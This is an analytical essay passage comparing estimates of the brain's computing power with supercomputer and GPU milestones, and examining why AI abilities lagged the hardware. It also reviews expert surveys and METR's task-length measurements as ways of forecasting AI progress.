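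The date when supercomputers reached 10¹⁸ FLOP/s also depends on numerical precision. Frontier, in Tennessee, was the first to sustain that speed with 64-bit numbers, and TOP500's *Highlights* (2022) put it at 1.1 × 10¹⁸. It ran six times faster on a test that allows less precise numbers. Fugaku had already passed 10¹⁸ on that test in 2020, so Legg's prediction for 2020 was right by that measure.

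Makers also quote peak speeds, which a machine could reach only if every part were always busy. ASCI White, a US weapons laboratory's computer, had a peak of 1.2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s but sustained only 7.3 × 10¹² (TOP500, 2003). It was the fastest computer from November 2000 until June 2002, when Japan's Earth Simulator replaced it with a sustained speed of 3.6 × 10¹³. TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 2002 to June 2004* calls the size of this jump unparalleled. Counting peak speed would therefore move the 10¹³ date from 2002 to 2000. The difference is smaller for LineShine, now the fastest machine, which sustains 80% of its peak (TOP500, 2026).

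Even sustained speeds can overstate what a machine can do, because the usual test, solving equations, needs a lot of arithmetic and relatively little movement of data. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reported that LineShine reached 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on that test but 2.2 × 10¹⁶ on one that makes it fetch data constantly. The machine averaged close to the lower speed when researchers simulated 86 billion neurons on it. If the brain's work is more like the second test, the world's fastest computer is only about twice as fast as Kurzweil's estimate. The gap between arithmetic and memory speeds has also been widening. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the memory speed of Nvidia's chips took more than three years to double.

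All these rules count only the purchase price of the hardware. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) also leaves out electricity and cooling, which matter more for a machine that runs all day.

Hardware prices can also rise, which none of the forecasters allowed for in their smooth curves. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reported in its update for the last quarter of 2026 that graphics card prices had risen 35% in three months. TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 6000 rumor points to a 2027 launch* gave prices as high as $9,000 for an RTX 5090. At that price, $1,000 buys about 1.2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which is roughly what it bought in 2017 and no longer enough to match Moravec's estimate for the brain.

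Over the longer term, computing is still getting cheaper. Epoch AI calculates that, after inflation, the performance a dollar buys in AI chips grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. Kurzweil had expected $1,000 in 1999 money to buy 10¹⁶ operations a second between 2020 and 2025. If graphics cards' performance per dollar grew by 49% a year from the RTX 5090 onwards, that would happen in about 2031 with 8-bit numbers and about 2036 with 32-bit ones.

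### From chess to robots

IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 using chips that could only evaluate chess positions. These chips gave it a speed equal to 3 million MIPS, while its general-purpose processors, Moravec noted, ran at only about a thousand MIPS. He predicted that machines would begin to match people in more common skills once general-purpose computers passed the speed of Deep Blue's chess chips.

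In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto entered a neural network, AlexNet, in a contest to label photographs. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses 15% of the time, against 26% for the runner-up. They had trained it on two gaming graphics cards that together ran at about 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s, almost the same speed Moravec had given for Deep Blue. Within three years, similar networks made fewer mistakes on this test than a person who had practised it.

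The years when supercomputers passed the estimates of the brain were much less eventful. In November 2005, eWeek's *IBM Dominates Semiannual Top 500 Supercomputer List* reported that IBM's BlueGene/L was nearly three times as fast as the average human brain. The machine ran at 2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the comparison was probably based on Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴. It had first passed that level in June, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from November 2004 to November 2007*. The most impressive AI of the year was in the Mojave Desert, where five driverless cars finished a 132-mile race. In the first such race, on a different course the year before, no car had got further than eight miles.

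TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 2008 to June 2009* describes how Roadrunner passed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in June 2008, partly by using an improved version of the Sony PlayStation 3's processor. TOP500's *November 2011* (2011) records the K computer passing 10¹⁶. IBM's Watson won *Jeopardy!* in February 2011 but could not have followed a conversation about its answers.

After 2012 the milestones came faster. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in March 2016. GPT-3 could write a plausible essay in 2020, though it often became incoherent. GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam in 2023. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, reported that judges took one later model for a person in 73% of five-minute conversations, which are much shorter than the interviews Kurzweil's bet requires.

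By late 2026 AI was much better at mathematics than most people, and in some areas better than anyone. In November a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that dates from 1859. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis djbinder posted in December, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months.

AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but they are less reliable in ordinary work than this suggests. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents, working without help, completed 46% of the research tasks from its staff that would take a person two to four hours.

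Robotics, Moravec's own field, is further behind. In a trial that Google DeepMind announced in November 2026, a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This skill is useful but narrow. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid on ten different tasks, and the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but a person can learn to drive in any city and can also do unrelated tasks such as cooking.

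Moravec had expected something like this. In *Mind Children* he observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving, which is now called Moravec's paradox. He thought evolution had spent hundreds of millions of years improving perception and movement, while abstract reasoning was recent and fairly shallow. He was right that physical skills would take machines longer, but he expected robots to take out the rubbish by 2010, which was too early.

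### How long the lag was

The lag between hardware and ability depends on the estimate of the brain and on which ability counts as comparable:

| Estimate | Supercomputer reached it | Years until AlphaGo | Years until GPT-4 | Years until the mathematics of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 2005 | 11 | 18 | 21 |
| 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 8 | 15 | 18 |
| 10¹⁶ | 2011 | 5 | 12 | 15 |
| 10¹⁸ | 2022 | AlphaGo came 6 years earlier | 1 | 4 |

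For general robotics, the lag from 10¹⁴ is already more than 21 years and still growing.

A long lag could mean that software was slow to arrive, or that the estimate was too low and the hardware did not yet match the brain on the date in the table. The dates alone can't show which explanation is right. Someone who accepts the estimate of 10¹⁸ can conclude from the last row that hardware and ability arrived almost together.

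Grace raised the same problem in 2015, when she calculated the hourly cost of running a brain's worth of computing. She got about $3 from Moravec's estimate and $1,000 from Kurzweil's. The three levels of detail that experts at a workshop had considered most plausible for simulating a brain gave $100,000, $1 billion and $1 trillion. If Moravec was right and hardware mattered far more than software, she wrote, "we would already be in the robot revolution". If it were certain that the world had passed human-level hardware uneventfully, that would rule out the view that hardware was overwhelmingly important. But the estimated dates for reaching that level spanned half a century, and in 2015 that period was only just beginning.

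She expected the cost of hardware matching Kurzweil's estimate to fall to $100 an hour, the price of an expensive worker, in about 2019. On Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025, chips that perform 10¹⁶ 8-bit operations a second cost roughly $60,000. Over three years of continuous use, that is a little over $2 an hour, excluding electricity and other data-centre costs. By this measure, the hardware is already cheaper than a minimum-wage worker in most rich countries, but AI has not replaced most workers. The strong view that cheap hardware is enough looks wrong for any estimate up to 10¹⁶.

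The lag almost disappears when measured from the $1,000 device, which was the standard Moravec cared about. Such a device reached 10¹⁴ in January 2025, counting 32-bit operations and adjusting for inflation, and AI transformed mathematics the next year. This close timing is partly luck, because developers didn't wait for $1,000 machines, as Moravec had expected them to. They spend billions on systems that run in data centres, where one copy of the software serves many people.

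### Why ability came later

One explanation is that training an AI system takes far more computing than running it. It predicts that an ability will appear not when a computer is fast enough to run the finished software, but when someone can afford to train it. The totals for three famous systems make a rough test possible. AlexNet's training took five or six days on two gaming cards, or at most 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³, and outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10²⁵. Dividing by each supercomputer's sustained speed gives the time it would have needed:

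| Supercomputer | AlexNet (2012) | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth Simulator, 2002 | 12 hours | 265 years | 18,000 years |
| BlueGene/L, 2005 | 3 hours | 70 years | 4,600 years |
| Roadrunner, 2008 | 24 minutes | 9 years | 620 years |
| K computer, 2011 | 2 minutes | 11 months | 60 years |
| Frontier, 2022 | 1 second | 3 days | 7 months |

The computing power needed for training explains the timing of GPT-4 very well. No machine on the list before the 2020s could have trained it in a reasonable time, and OpenAI released it within a year of Frontier's debut. This requirement explains the timing of GPT-3 less well, since the K computer could have trained it by the end of 2012, and it doesn't explain the timing of AlexNet at all.

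The difference between running and training is even clearer for a newer model. DeepSeek-V3 does about 74 billion FLOP for each token it produces. In 2002 the Earth Simulator could do arithmetic fast enough to produce nearly 500 tokens a second, and it had enough memory to hold the model. Even if slow data movement had cut the machine's speed to 1%, the model would have written about as fast as most people read. Training DeepSeek-V3 on the same machine would have taken about 2,900 years. Better models now exist, and DeepSeek-V3 is not a human mind, but in 2002 it would have seemed close to one. Hardware good enough to run it existed more than twenty years before the software did, as Moravec's lower estimates would lead one to expect.

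Another explanation is that AI researchers couldn't use the biggest machines. The Earth Simulator ran climate models, and BlueGene/L belonged to a nuclear weapons laboratory. If so, any field that did get big machines should have succeeded early, and the others should have progressed rapidly once the money arrived. Chess fits the first prediction, since computer companies had lent its programmers their best machines. By Moravec's account, later chess programs examined ten million times as many positions as the early ones. The second prediction fits the years after 2012, when companies began spending heavily and the computing used in the largest AI projects doubled every three or four months for several years. By 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI had a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips that could do about 10²⁰ operations a second with 16-bit numbers.

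Access to fast computers also helps explain AlexNet. A good desktop computer of 2002 would have needed about ten years to train it. The alternative was to borrow the Earth Simulator supercomputer for a night, and again for every idea that failed. Moravec had the same complaint about slow machines in the 1970s. But access was clearly not enough. IBM's researchers used one of the world's fastest computers for their cat-scale brain simulation in 2009, and another group used the K computer to simulate 1.7 billion neurons in 2013. Neither group trained anything like AlexNet, because both were trying to simulate neurons.

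The remaining explanation is that the methods and the data did not exist yet. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs in ImageNet, a collection that researchers introduced in 2009 after paying thousands of people over the internet to sort the pictures. Nobody could have supplied that collection in 2002, however powerful their computer. GPT-3 depended on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and on the large amount of text on the web. If methods and data were the obstacle, AI should gain abilities in the order in which developers find enough examples to learn from and an easy way to check the results, and the dates when hardware reached the estimates should be of little use in predicting that order.

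This explanation fits the contrast between mathematics and robotics better than the other two do. People have written down an enormous amount of mathematics, and a computer can check a formal proof, so developers can train an AI system on millions of problems and check its answers immediately. There is no comparable record of how much force people use to pick up a wet glass. The companies that build the best language models also work on robots and can use the same chips for both, so poor access to chips can't explain why robots are behind. A robot has to react quickly and may carry only a small computer, but models that ran in data centres and controlled a simulated body still failed often when Artificial Analysis tested them.

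Moravec would have blamed hardware, since he believed that sensing and movement take up most of the brain's computing. But a single modern data-centre chip exceeds his own estimate for the whole brain, 10¹⁴ operations a second. Hardware may still be the explanation if robots need far more *training* compute than language models do. This is hard to rule out, because nobody has trained a robot on an amount of experience comparable to the text used to train GPT-4.

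The three explanations also depend on one another. Researchers had built networks of AlexNet's general type since the 1980s, but few thought they were worth scaling up until cheap graphics cards made it possible to try. Faster hardware led researchers to pursue these methods, but about a decade after machines had reached the estimates.

### What the experts expected

Surveys offer a way to forecast AI without estimating the brain's speed. Katja Grace of AI Impacts and various colleagues have asked researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences for the year by which there is a 50% chance of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They asked separately about the full automation of every occupation. Their combined forecasts were:

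| Survey | Researchers who answered | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the last two surveys, so the researchers were probably reacting to what AI could do rather than to any new estimate of how much computing it needed.

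The wording of the question affected the researchers' forecasts more than anything that happened in AI. A machine that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, yet the researchers put the date for all jobs about 70 to 100 years after the date for all tasks. Neither date therefore seems a reliable measure of what experts believe.

Their forecasts for particular tasks are easier to check. In 2016 the median researcher expected AI to write a good high-school essay in about 2026, win the Putnam, a difficult undergraduate mathematics competition, in about 2050, and prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals in about 2060. AI wrote such essays several years early and proved such theorems more than 30 years early. The same researchers expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022, but they could not do so by then. These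 errors are surprising because Moravec's paradox was almost thirty years old in 2016.

The forecasts based on computing look better so far. Kurzweil's date of 2029 and Legg's of 2028 were far outside mainstream opinion when first published, but surveys have since moved towards them. Cotra's original median of about 2050 was earlier than the date researchers gave in 2022 but later than the one they gave in 2023. None of these forecasts has come true yet, because AI doesn't fully meet any of the definitions. Even if AI meets Kurzweil's definition in 2029, that won't show that his reasoning was right, since it relied partly on brain scanning, which turned out not to matter.

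Reviews of older predictions give little help in choosing between methods. *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, is best known for finding that experts did no better than anyone else. Grace discovered that this finding rested on a spreadsheet error. Armstrong and Sotala had read a column as showing who was an expert when it recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, and they agreed that they had made a mistake. The finding that predictions cluster 15 to 25 years ahead does not depend on that column.

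In *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (2016), written for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser found that people exaggerate how often AI researchers promised that thinking machines would arrive soon. A few famous people did predict this, mostly between 1956 and 1973. Herbert Simon, for example, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. But when Donald Michie surveyed 67 computer scientists in 1972, almost all of them thought human-level AI was at least 20 years away, and many said 50 or more. The failed predictions of a few optimists are therefore a weak reason to dismiss later forecasts. In a 2019 review, Muehlhauser found very little evidence on how accurate long-range forecasts of any kind have been, because most were too vague to score and few included probabilities.

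METR, a non-profit group that tests AI models, measures progress directly by timing skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then finding the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues reported that this length was about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019, a few minutes for GPT-4 and about an hour for the best model of early 2025. It had doubled roughly every seven months. By late 2026 it would have reached eight hours at that pace, or nearly a working week at the faster pace they saw in 2024. Agents that often finish a day's work are consistent with both projections.

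This method doesn't require guessing how fast the brain is, and a forecaster can check within months whether the trend is holding. But it does require guessing how long a task a machine must complete before it can replace a person. Kwa and colleagues used a month of work as their example and expected AI to reach it between about 2028 and 2031, close to Kurzweil's and Legg's dates for human-level AI. Their tasks also had clear instructions and results a program could score, which suits AI better than most jobs do. Later in 2025, METR looked at other kinds of work and found that models could complete only much shorter tasks if they had to look at a screen and click on things.
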